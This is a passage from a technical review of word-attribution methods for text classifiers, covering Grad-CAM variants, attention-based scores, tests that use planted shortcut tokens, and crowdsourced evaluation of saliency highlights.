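The most direct comparison is with the same scores computed at the embeddings of the same model. Decoded Grad-CAM does better on both collections, but Hou and Castanon chose the best layers using the results of these same tests, which biases the comparison in its favor. On SST-2, all four layers in their table, from the fifth to the eighth, beat the embeddings, so the gain there is probably real. On AG News, the gain depends more on the choice of layer. When they replaced gradient times activation with plain gradients, the sixth layer slightly beat the embeddings in the revealing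 game (0.891 against 0.883), but the fifth and seventh did worse.

Hou and Castanon say an advantage of their method is that it needs no labelled data. But the user has to choose a layer, and choosing it by accuracy in these games requires labelled texts. A user without labels could instead check how often the classifier makes the same prediction on the masked text as on the original.

The tables also leave out the simplest alternative, which is to assign each seventh-layer score to the word in the same position. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the decoding and how much from moving to a later layer.

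Hou and Castanon then looked at which words mattered across a whole collection. They added up each token's scores over all texts with the same predicted label, gave more weight to tokens rare in Wikipedia, and listed the top 50 for each label. On SST-2, the two lists from Decoded Grad-CAM had no tokens in common, while those from integrated gradients shared five, including "dumb", "creepy", "stupid" and "tedious". On AG News, Decoded Grad-CAM's lists for world news and sport also had no tokens in common, but the lists from Shapley values shared 20, including "Reuters", "Thursday" and "yesterday".

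Hou and Castanon take this as a sign that their words indicate the class. The lists do look more sensible, but that makes them more plausible to people, not necessarily more accurate about the classifier. A classifier might use "stupid" as evidence for both positive and negative reviews, since a critic can praise a film for being "never stupid", and a news classifier might respond to the name of an agency. Hou and Castanon suggest that words like these do well in the hiding game partly because removing them makes the text unnatural. This is possible, but the overlap counts don't show whether the classifier relied on those words in the original texts.

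### Attention weights multiplied by their gradients

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, apply Grad-CAM's idea to the attention weights instead of the lists of numbers. An attention weight links one token to another, so it seems a natural place to look for a word's influence. For every weight in every head and layer, Grad-SAM computes the gradient of the class score, sets it to zero if negative, and multiplies it by the weight. A word's score is the average of these products over all the attention it receives.

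In the "not good" example, a small increase in the weight on "not" raises the score by 4 times as much, so its gradient is 4. The gradient for "good" is 1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.75 × 4 = 3 for "not" and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for "good", which are exactly their contributions. The method works here because the example has only one layer. In a second layer, any attention to the position of "good" would count towards "good", even though that position would mostly hold information from "not".

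Barkan and colleagues discard negative gradients because they found that many attention weights near zero had negative gradients, which together could outweigh the few large positive ones. In one of their tests, BERT classifiers saw only the top 20 per cent of the tokens, or 30 per cent for the long film reviews in the IMDB collection. The classifiers were scored by F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

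| Word score | SST | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Positive gradients alone | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| Full text | 0.904 | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Discarding negative gradients clearly helps, but multiplying by the attention weights then adds at most 0.01, so almost all of the information is in the gradients. Barkan and colleagues also masked the top 20 per cent of the words and measured the loss of accuracy. Grad-SAM caused the biggest loss on three of their four tasks, but on AG News the attention from the special classification token caused a larger one (0.177 against 0.140).

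Chefer and colleagues dealt with the mixing between layers more directly, with a method that *DEX-AR* (2026) sets out as a formula. It keeps a table of how relevant each input word is to each position. At the start, every position is relevant only to its own word. At each layer, the method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, adds up the heads, removes negative values, and uses the result to update the table:

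new table = old table + (weighted attention × old table)

If a position in the second layer attends to the position of "good", it also takes on the shares the table records there, including the large share for "not". This seems a better basis for redistributing scores than the language-model head, because it follows the attention the network used. It still leaves out a good deal, including the computation each layer performs on every position after self-attention.

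### Does attention explain anything by itself?

Grad-SAM combines attention with gradients partly because researchers had spent two years arguing about whether attention alone could explain a prediction. Many papers had presented attention weights as explanations, since the model already computes them for every prediction and they give one number per token. According to Bastings and Filippova, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention often had little correlation with gradient-based scores, and that completely different weights could often lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith changed the weights and found that the largest often did not mark the most important parts of the input. Pruthi and colleagues trained models that gave little attention to certain words but demonstrably relied on them.

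Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that none of this ruled out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it might explain a prediction. Others questioned the choice of task. The early studies mostly used older networks with a single attention mechanism, which classified texts almost as well when the attention weights were random. Attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it, but it might explain more in translation, where models need it.

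Brunner and colleagues extended the case against attention as an explanation to transformers, proving that different attention weights can give the same result. Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2, but weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also give 2. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so its output is the same. In a real model, each token's value is a list of numbers, and different weights can give the same result whenever the number of tokens exceeds the list's length by more than one. BERT's lists have 64 numbers, so for an ordinary film review, infinitely many sets of weights give the same result.

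The network does compute one particular set of attention weights, but parts of them may cancel out and have no effect on the prediction. Brunner and colleagues therefore subtract those parts and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on a special token that separates sentences. The peak disappears in effective attention, so it was not a sign of importance.

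Bastings and Filippova argue that an attention weight describes only one step of the computation, often at positions that already combine information from several words, while a gradient with respect to the embeddings covers the whole computation from word to label. They see no reason to prefer attention when a developer wants to know which words mattered, though they accept that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile in itself. In 2026, Liu and colleagues similarly warn that attention-based scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

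A more basic objection to using raw attention for text classifiers is also that the network computes the attention weights before the class scores, so the weights are the same whichever label a user asks about. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) confirmed this in *Contrast-CAT* by ranking the words of each text once for the predicted label and once for another. The correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 on all four of their collections with raw attention, and between 0.08 and 0.28 with Grad-SAM. Raw attention may still point to words that matter, but it cannot show whether "happy" counted for or against a positive label.

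### Comparing a text with texts of another class

Han and colleagues also retested the older methods on BERT. They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the words, most important first, and summarised the fall in the probability of the predicted label. Higher numbers are better. Qiang and colleagues published the CAT and AttCAT methods in 2022.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
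| Raw attention, last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| CAT (gradient × activation) | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.632 |
| AttCAT (CAT × attention) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Grad-SAM did worse than raw attention on all four collections, the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues' tests suggest. The two comparisons differ in several ways. Han and colleagues took raw attention from the last layer only and removed up to 90 per cent of the words, while Barkan and colleagues used all the layers and removed 20 per cent. When Han and colleagues removed the least important words first, Grad-SAM beat raw attention on IMDB but not on the other three collections, so its advantage evidently depends on how the test is done.

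CAT multiplies gradients by activations, as Hou and Castanon do, but assigns each score to the word in that position. It still beats raw attention and Grad-SAM on all four collections. Han and colleagues did not test Decoded Grad-CAM, so there is still no direct comparison. But CAT's results suggest that a position's connection to its own word is strong enough for such scores to be useful without decoding.

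Their own method, Contrast-CAT, addresses a different fault. Activations contain much that has nothing to do with the label, such as grammar, and this can distort the scores. In the review "It is very slow", which BERT labelled negative, AttCAT failed to highlight "slow". Contrast-CAT therefore subtracts the activations of a reference text, one to which the classifier gives almost no chance of having the label in question:

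word score = sum, over all layers, of attention × gradient × (activation − reference activation)

The method multiplies every feature by the gradient and averages the attention over the heads. Subtracting a reference text resembles using a baseline in integrated gradients, except that the reference is a real text of another class instead of a blank one. On the Amazon reviews, the deletion score was 0.703 with references from another class, 0.513 with random references and 0.144 with references from the same class. Subtracting a text of the same class presumably removes the information that the explanation should show.

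These results need some caution. Contrast-CAT makes a separate set of scores for each of 30 reference texts per class, runs a deletion test on every set, and averages only the sets that do unusually well. Han and colleagues then evaluate the average with another deletion test. This selection gives Contrast-CAT an advantage over methods that don't use a deletion test to choose their explanations, and any bias the classifier has toward unnatural, shortened texts would carry over into the final score.

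The experiment also complicates Hou and Castanon's case for the later layers. Contrast-CAT did best with all 12 layers, where its deletion score was about 1.5 times as high as with only the second-to-last layer. The two methods are too different for this comparison to settle the matter, but it seems unwise to assume that a text classifier's early layers contain only noise.

Other recent methods also combine attention with other information. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses attention weights to set how much each token counts when measuring a classifier's sensitivity to a concept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine attention-based token weights with gradients to explain models that generate text one token at a time.

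## Testing word scores with planted shortcuts

Explanation methods often disagree about which words in a text mattered, and it is hard to tell which method is right because nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relied on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. In a sentence that mentions Eastwood, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients scored it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked certain names to a label could not tell whether this sentence supported that suspicion.

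*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, shows the example with LIME's score in the middle instead of at the bottom. LIME alters copies of the text at random, so its scores can change from one run to the next.

Bastings and colleagues got round the problem by choosing for themselves which words the classifier would have to rely on.

### How to plant a shortcut

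They made up tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, such as #0 and #1, and inserted them at random positions in copies of randomly chosen training texts. The tokens fix the label of each copy, whatever the rest of the text says. Each experiment used one of three rules:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 |
| Token in context | #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third planted token is also in the text |
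| Ordered pair | #0 before #1 means label 0, and #1 before #0 means label 1 |

Filippova and Ebert call the tokens zeroa and onea. Their example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", has the negative label despite the praise because zeroa comes first. Without onea, the phrase would keep its positive label.

The rules with more than one token imitate shortcuts that real classifiers learn. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on long film reviews tend to ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but "3" alone doesn't indicate a negative review.

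The altered copies made each training set 20 per cent larger. For the rules with more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also put single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier had to learn the whole rule rather than treat every planted token as a signal.

They used three datasets. The SST-2 sentences have about 20 tokens each, and the IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. Toxicity contains comments by Wikipedia editors, 9 per cent of which are toxic, and one toxic phrase is enough for a comment to be labelled toxic. On each dataset they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and keeps a running memory.

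Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every classifier trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7 per cent correctly. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the other words in these texts did not help. The average drop in accuracy on ordinary texts was at most 0.6 percentage points for each combination of dataset and network.

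This is much better evidence than a deletion test provides, because a classifier could not get nearly every label right without using the planted tokens. But a word like "charming" may still have raised the positive score a little, even where the planted tokens determined the label. The test therefore shows which tokens should be at the top of the ranking, but not how the rest should be ordered.

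### Two ways to mark a ranking

The first measure, precision at k, looks only at the top of a method's ranking, where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut:

precision at k = number of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

Suppose a method ranks #0 first, "charming" second and #1 third among the tokens of "a charming and #0 fun #1 movie". Only one of the top two tokens is planted, so precision is 1/2, and the reader has to go down to rank 3 to find both planted tokens. If the method ranks both planted tokens at the top in another text, its precision there is 1 and the rank is 2. Over the two texts, precision averages 0.75 and the mean rank is 2.5. A perfect method would have an average precision of 1 and a mean rank of 2.

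Mean rank helps to interpret a precision of about 0.5, which can mean that a method always finds one token of a pair but ranks the other low. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in Toxicity, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, while the plain average of the gradients had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21. The plain average was therefore slightly more precise but ranked the missing token much lower.

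### The simplest method won on BERT

The table shows the precision of the main methods. Each cell gives the results for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The results for integrated gradients and LIME use settings that worked fairly well.

| Network and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
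| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
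| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.88, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| LSTM, random order | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.06 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens, and its mean rank was 1 or 2 in every test. On the LSTM, it usually found only half of a two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues note that researchers sometimes consider the gradient norm unsuitable because it has no sign.

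Gradient times input, by contrast, worked well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because each layer adds its input to its output, but they did not test this.

A method that finds single-token shortcuts may still miss slightly harder ones. For the LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut. Its mean rank for that shortcut was 212, so a reader would have had to go through most of a typical review to find both tokens. LIME was the most consistent method across the two networks, but the version in the table needs 3,000 runs of the classifier for each text.

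These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may not mean much. But the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 on BERT is too large to dismiss for that reason, especially as it recurs across datasets.

Attention was not among the methods tested, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested it with a planted cue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention learned to label over 97 per cent of reviews correctly, which was possible only by using the articles. The articles got 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they got an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention.

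### Settings that changed the result

On BERT, averaging a token's gradients instead of taking their norm reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41 for single tokens in SST-2. Positive and negative gradients cancel in an average but not in a norm. Whether the norm added up absolute values or squares made no difference on BERT.

The gradient norm and gradient times input also performed almost the same whether they were calculated from the class score or the probability. For one text, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the class score multiplied by the same positive number for every token, so the tokens' ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients combines gradients from many points along a path, and that number changes between points, so the ranking can differ. With a mask baseline on BERT, the precision of integrated gradients for single tokens in Toxicity was 0.70 from class scores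 and 0.28 from probabilities.

The baseline mattered as well. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.28 with the padding token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with the mask token. This fits Madsen and colleagues' argument that a mask baseline makes sense for a network trained to fill in masks. But padding did slightly better than the mask on single tokens in SST-2 (0.79 against 0.71). Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 rarely helped.

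With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT, to two decimals, as gradient times input in all nine tests. This may be because BERT rescales each token's numbers to a standard size right after the embedding step. If the program computes the gradients before this rescaling, shrinking an embedding towards zero has almost no effect until very little of it is left. Both methods rely on that effect, so both would have little to measure. This would also explain why gradient times input did so badly on BERT.

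LIME's precision depended on which token replaced the removed words. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the unknown token, which stands in for words outside the vocabulary, and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown token appeared during BERT's training for the task and the mask token did not. For the single-token shortcut in Toxicity, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of the text to 0.98 with 1,000.

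Someone who reports only that "integrated gradients" failed or succeeded has therefore left out most of what decided the result.

### Would a method pass by highlighting anything strange?

Bastings and colleagues calculated both measures only on texts that contain the whole shortcut, so a method that gave high scores to any unusual token, whether or not it affected the label, would do very well. They could have tested for this with texts containing a lone planted token, which their classifiers had learned to ignore, but they don't report such a test. The gradient norm's success on BERT is strong evidence that it finds planted tokens when they matter, but weaker evidence that it gives low scores to other unusual tokens.

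Zhou and colleagues did include misleading words in a second experiment. Only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were irrelevant. They tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Almost all the words these models selected were articles, but some came from the irrelevant half, so a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which articles affected the label.

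Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted the names of real actors, a less strange shortcut than #0. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. During training, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. With the names in just 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one. With the names in 1 per cent, the classifier misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. Misleading names still reduced accuracy by 4 points when only 80 per cent of the reviews with a name had the matching label.

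Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the names in 1,000 positive reviews, once with the planted name and once with a random one. A method has to distinguish the planted name from the random one, so one that highlights every name would fail. LIME and their own method both separated the two better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads that push the classifier towards a label and traces that push back to the tokens. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 with those heads switched off, which suggests that the heads carried much of the shortcut.

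The gradient norm was not in this comparison, so it is unclear whether its success on BERT would carry over. The right answer is also less certain than with #0 and #1, because the planted name changed many labels but far from all. A low score for the name in a particular review may therefore be correct. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could highlight the full stop if GPT-2 collects the meaning of a whole sentence there.

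The right answer is even harder to know when nobody planted the shortcut. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) used 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numerical rating. Replacing the rating with the opposite extreme changed BERT's label in 38 per cent of them. Plain gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64 per cent of the reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78 per cent. Random scores did so in only 1.7 per cent, so both methods were clearly detecting the ratings. But in many reviews the rating did not decide the label, so neither 64 nor 78 per cent can be read as a success rate.

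Known causes can also help check a faithfulness test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a score near zero on ordinary film-review sentences could mean that the explanation method is bad or that the test cannot detect a good one. To find out which, it uses sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and pairs each with a copy that lacks the word. A working test should register the change in sentiment. Each sentence has only one such word because a second would still carry the sentiment after the first was removed.

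A method can find the right token without showing which label it supports. Filippova and Ebert display their examples in the Learning Interpretability Tool, whose tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* illustrates the problem. Changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a sometimes exciting film" switches the classifier's label from negative to positive but hardly changes the gradient norm scores. The tutorial recommends using highlights to form hypotheses and then editing the text to test them. Here, such edits would show which label each word supports.

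### When the cause is not a word

Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of words because the methods give one score to each token. They doubt that people could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Filippova and Ebert say that developers who suspect a shortcut based on syntax or on overlap between two sentences should repeat the test with a shortcut of that kind.

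Highlights can fail to reveal a shortcut even if every word's score is right. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another may learn to predict yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the example of "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". Every word in the second sentence also occurs in the first, so a faithful heat map might colour the whole second sentence without showing the reader that the repetition was the reason. They propose retrieving training examples that influenced the prediction and highlighting words in those, which makes a pattern across examples easier to notice.

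Highlights also cannot show when a missing word caused the label. If a classifier learns that reviews without "#1" are negative, the reason for a negative label is not in the text. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where explanation methods often detected the presence of a planted watermark better than its absence.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing grammar. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. A BERT classifier had to tell the versions apart. In one set they changed every gendered word, so that "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other they changed only words that refer to the subject, giving "He touches the heart of his Aunt", so the classifier had to distinguish those words from other gendered words.

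For most methods, the share of the total score that fell on the changed words stayed below 0.25 on the subject-only sentences and was often higher on the others. This may be partly because grammar is harder to explain, but the subject-only sentences also have fewer changed words, so random highlights would score lower on them too.

Integrated gradients did best on BERT in both sets, unlike in the planted-token tests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wilming and colleagues count a word as correct if it is statistically linked to the label, whether or not the classifier used it. A pretrained BERT may also associate "kitchen" with women, and a faithful explanation would then score lower for highlighting that word. On BERT, every explanation method scored lower than a simple table of correlations between words and labels, built without the classifier. The benchmark is therefore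 better at testing whether highlights match the data than whether they match the classifier.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this uncertainty by setting the networks' weights by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains certain pairs in the right order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two LSTMs that solve it perfectly. One counts letters and pairs, and the other moves between a few internal states as it reads.

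The explanations differed greatly between the two networks, even though the networks always gave the same answers. Hao removed letters in order of score, highest first, until no pair was left. The best possible order removes 42.7 per cent of a string on average, and a random order removes 96.1 per cent. Removing letters by their integrated gradients scores took out 47.5 per cent for the counting network, close to perfect, but 94.9 per cent for the other network, hardly better than chance. On a third network, which matches opening and closing brackets, all the gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero because the network was saturated.

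Hao's weights are more extreme than those of most trained networks, so saturation is probably a smaller problem in practice. But the comparison of the two LSTMs shows that a method can succeed on one network and fail on another that follows the same rule. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on planted tokens, because developers seldom know how their own classifier carries out a rule.

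Ordinary sentiment may be difficult for a different reason, since the evidence is often spread over many words. In masking tests on Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found several methods competitive when the answer depended on one short span. On IMDB reviews, every method except the paper's own did much worse.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real classifier. The developer trains a similar classifier that has to use a known cue, then checks whether the method finds that cue. This requires an extra round of training, but it tests the method on the developer's own kind of network and text. For a BERT classifier suspected of relying on particular words, the gradient norm is a sensible method to try first. If the suspected fault is grammatical, the test needs a grammatical cue, and the developer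 may find that no set of highlighted words can express it.

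## What readers can infer from highlighted words and highlighted pixels

Tests with planted shortcuts check whether a method finds the words a classifier used, but not what people conclude from those words. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, hid most of a text and asked people to guess its label from the words a method had ranked highest.

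One study used BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews and AG News items, and 100 texts from each collection that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Seven explanation methods ranked the words of every text, and a random ranking was the baseline. Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original order, with a dot for each hidden word. For a review, they could answer "positive", "negative" or "I don't know". Five people judged each display, which counted as a success if the true label got more votes than any other answer. Four hundred workers judged these texts, and another 400 judged texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly.

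A method's overall score is its average success rate over the five lengths, with a little more weight on the lengths that people found harder.

### LIME comes last with people and first in deletion tests

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had already run the two usual deletion tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, on a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews. The table shows their results beside the crowd scores. DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods, traces contributions back through the network's layers.

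| Method | Crowd score, reviews | Crowd score, news | Sufficiency, reviews (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, reviews (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Plain gradients | 79.5 | 72.9 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Attention | 78.5 | 76.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 71.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
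| Random order | 42.9 | 64.1 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The attention scores from the crowd study are averages over all layers. The seventh method, which used attention from the last layer alone, scored 66.9 on reviews and 72.8 on news.

LIME did worse than random words with the crowd, yet it won both deletion tests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without looking inside. LIME makes thousands of copies of a text with words missing at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives each word a weight, so that adding up the weights of the words in a copy roughly predicts the classifier's output for that copy. The best weights make this error as small as possible:

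error = sum, over all copies, of closeness to the original × (classifier's probability − predicted probability)²

LIME learns from copies of the text with words missing, and copies that keep most of the text count for more because they are closer to the original. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits how many words can have a weight (ten in most of the 2016 experiments). Pruthi and colleagues note that learning from texts with missing words gives LIME its advantage in deletion tests.

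LIME may have ranked last with the crowd partly because of its settings. Lu and colleagues ran every method with the default settings of Captum, a standard software package. According to its documentation, Captum's *Lime* uses 25 altered copies of each text by default, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000. It also treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user groups them. If the input was BERT's embeddings, which have 768 numbers per token, LIME would have had to estimate nearly 200,000 weights from 25 copies of a 256-token review.

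The resulting rankings would be close to arbitrary, and LIME's results were consistent with that. LIME shared between 28 and 30 per cent of its top 40 words in a review with each of the other methods, while attention and plain gradients shared 57.5 per cent with each other.

LIME did much better when Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tuned its settings for *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*. They showed 30 students ten words from each of 50 IMDB reviews. Excluding the 19 per cent of cases in which they couldn't decide, the students named the right sentiment from LIME's words 84 per cent of the time. Counting those cases as failures lowers the figure to about 68 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for ten LIME words in the crowd study. The classifiers and scoring differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make it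 unwise to conclude that people cannot use LIME.

### Guessing the label is not understanding the classifier

Even with perfect settings, the two rankings could disagree without either being wrong. The crowd had to guess each text's true label. A program that highlighted "wonderful" and "awful" wherever they occurred would help people do this very well, even with no access to the classifier. The crowd study therefore measures a kind of plausibility, while deletion tests measure how words affect the classifier.

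Lu and colleagues argue that people should ultimately decide how interpretable a method is, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people cannot judge whether it is faithful. A better deletion score also does not always bring more agreement with people. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) reports that the largest model had the best comprehensiveness, a deletion score, on all three datasets, while the overlap between LIME's words and human highlights stayed the same across model sizes.

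Testing readers on misclassified texts could have helped distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, because the true label and the classifier's label differ. If a classifier wrongly labels a review negative, a faithful explanation should show the words that led to that label, and readers who see them should tend to guess "negative" too. If readers tend to guess the true label instead, that would suggest the explanation is not faithful.

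People recovered the true label of 12 to 33 out of 100 misclassified reviews from five words, depending on the method. Lu and colleagues take such low figures as evidence that the highlights expose the classifier's mistake. But people also did worse on misclassified texts when they saw 40 random words. They got 38 of the misclassified reviews right, compared with 54 of the correctly classified ones, and 24 of the misclassified news texts, compared with 73. The misclassified texts were evidently hard for people as well as for BERT. The published counts cover only the true label, so they don't show how often people guessed the label that the classifier had chosen, which would have been more useful to know.

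For the misclassified news, the top five words from integrated gradients led people to the true topic in 50 of 100 cases, while no other method got above 29. With 40 words, the count for integrated gradients dropped to 26. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method may highlight words that the classifier could have learned to use. Such words might help a developer improve the classifier, but they would not explain why it chose the wrong topic.

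Pruthi and colleagues had 30 workers study 40 film reviews with a classifier's labels and some words highlighted, then predict its labels for 20 new reviews without highlights. The classifier had mislabelled half of all the reviews, so workers could not rely on judging the sentiment correctly. Workers who had seen LIME's highlights were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for attention highlights and 75 per cent for random ones. With ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant. The study gives no sign that the highlights helped, but it can't show that highlights are useless.

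Highlights have helped people when the fault was easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on its test set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about religion, which had no such headers, accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A second classifier, trained without many such words, reached 69.0 per cent on the web pages, although it scored lower than the first on the original test set, at 88.6 per cent.

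Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations for both classifiers, with six words for each of six texts, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose the second, which had the lower test score. Workers needed only some knowledge of religion to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with it. They would find it much harder to notice that a film-review classifier gives slightly too much weight to "plot", because "plot" looks like a sensible word to use.

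### When more words make people less accurate

Lu and colleagues also noticed that people sometimes recognised a text's label from a few words but not when they saw more. They call this a Flip. With the words chosen by integrated gradients, people correctly judged one review as negative from its top 5 and top 10 words, which included "problem" and "ruins", but not from its top 20, 30 or 40. Lu and colleagues think "well" and "movie" may have misled people.

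Flips occurred in 18 of the 100 reviews for attention averaged over all layers, 28 for integrated gradients, 42 for random words, and 54 each for LIME and gradient times input. Flips were less common in the news items, with 15 for integrated gradients. A few words such as "striker" and "goal" are enough to identify a sports story, and its other words rarely point to another topic, whereas a mostly negative review may well praise the music.

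However, each worker saw a text only once, so a Flip compares different groups of five people and doesn't show that any reader changed their mind. Some Flips must be due to chance. Suppose each group gets a text right nine times out of ten, however many words it sees. Over five lengths, the probability that one group gets the text right and a group shown more words gets it wrong is about 34 per cent. A count of 28 in 100 could therefore arise even if the extra words never misled anyone. To find out how many Flips the extra words caused, Lu and colleagues would have had to show the same words to a second group and count how often the verdict changed.

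The averages are more reliable, and they show that extra words don't always help much. For the news items, the success rate with integrated gradients was 79 per cent for 5 words, 87 per cent for 20 and 80 per cent for 40.

Lu and colleagues contrast this with images. Once people can see a cat from 5 or 10 per cent of the pixels, revealing more of the same picture will almost never hide the cat. They give two exceptions. The picture may also contain a dog, which becomes a rival answer as more pixels are revealed. More rarely, the revealed pixels may be arranged in the shape of the animal, such as patches of grey sky that form a cat's head, and the shape disappears as the rest of the sky fills in.

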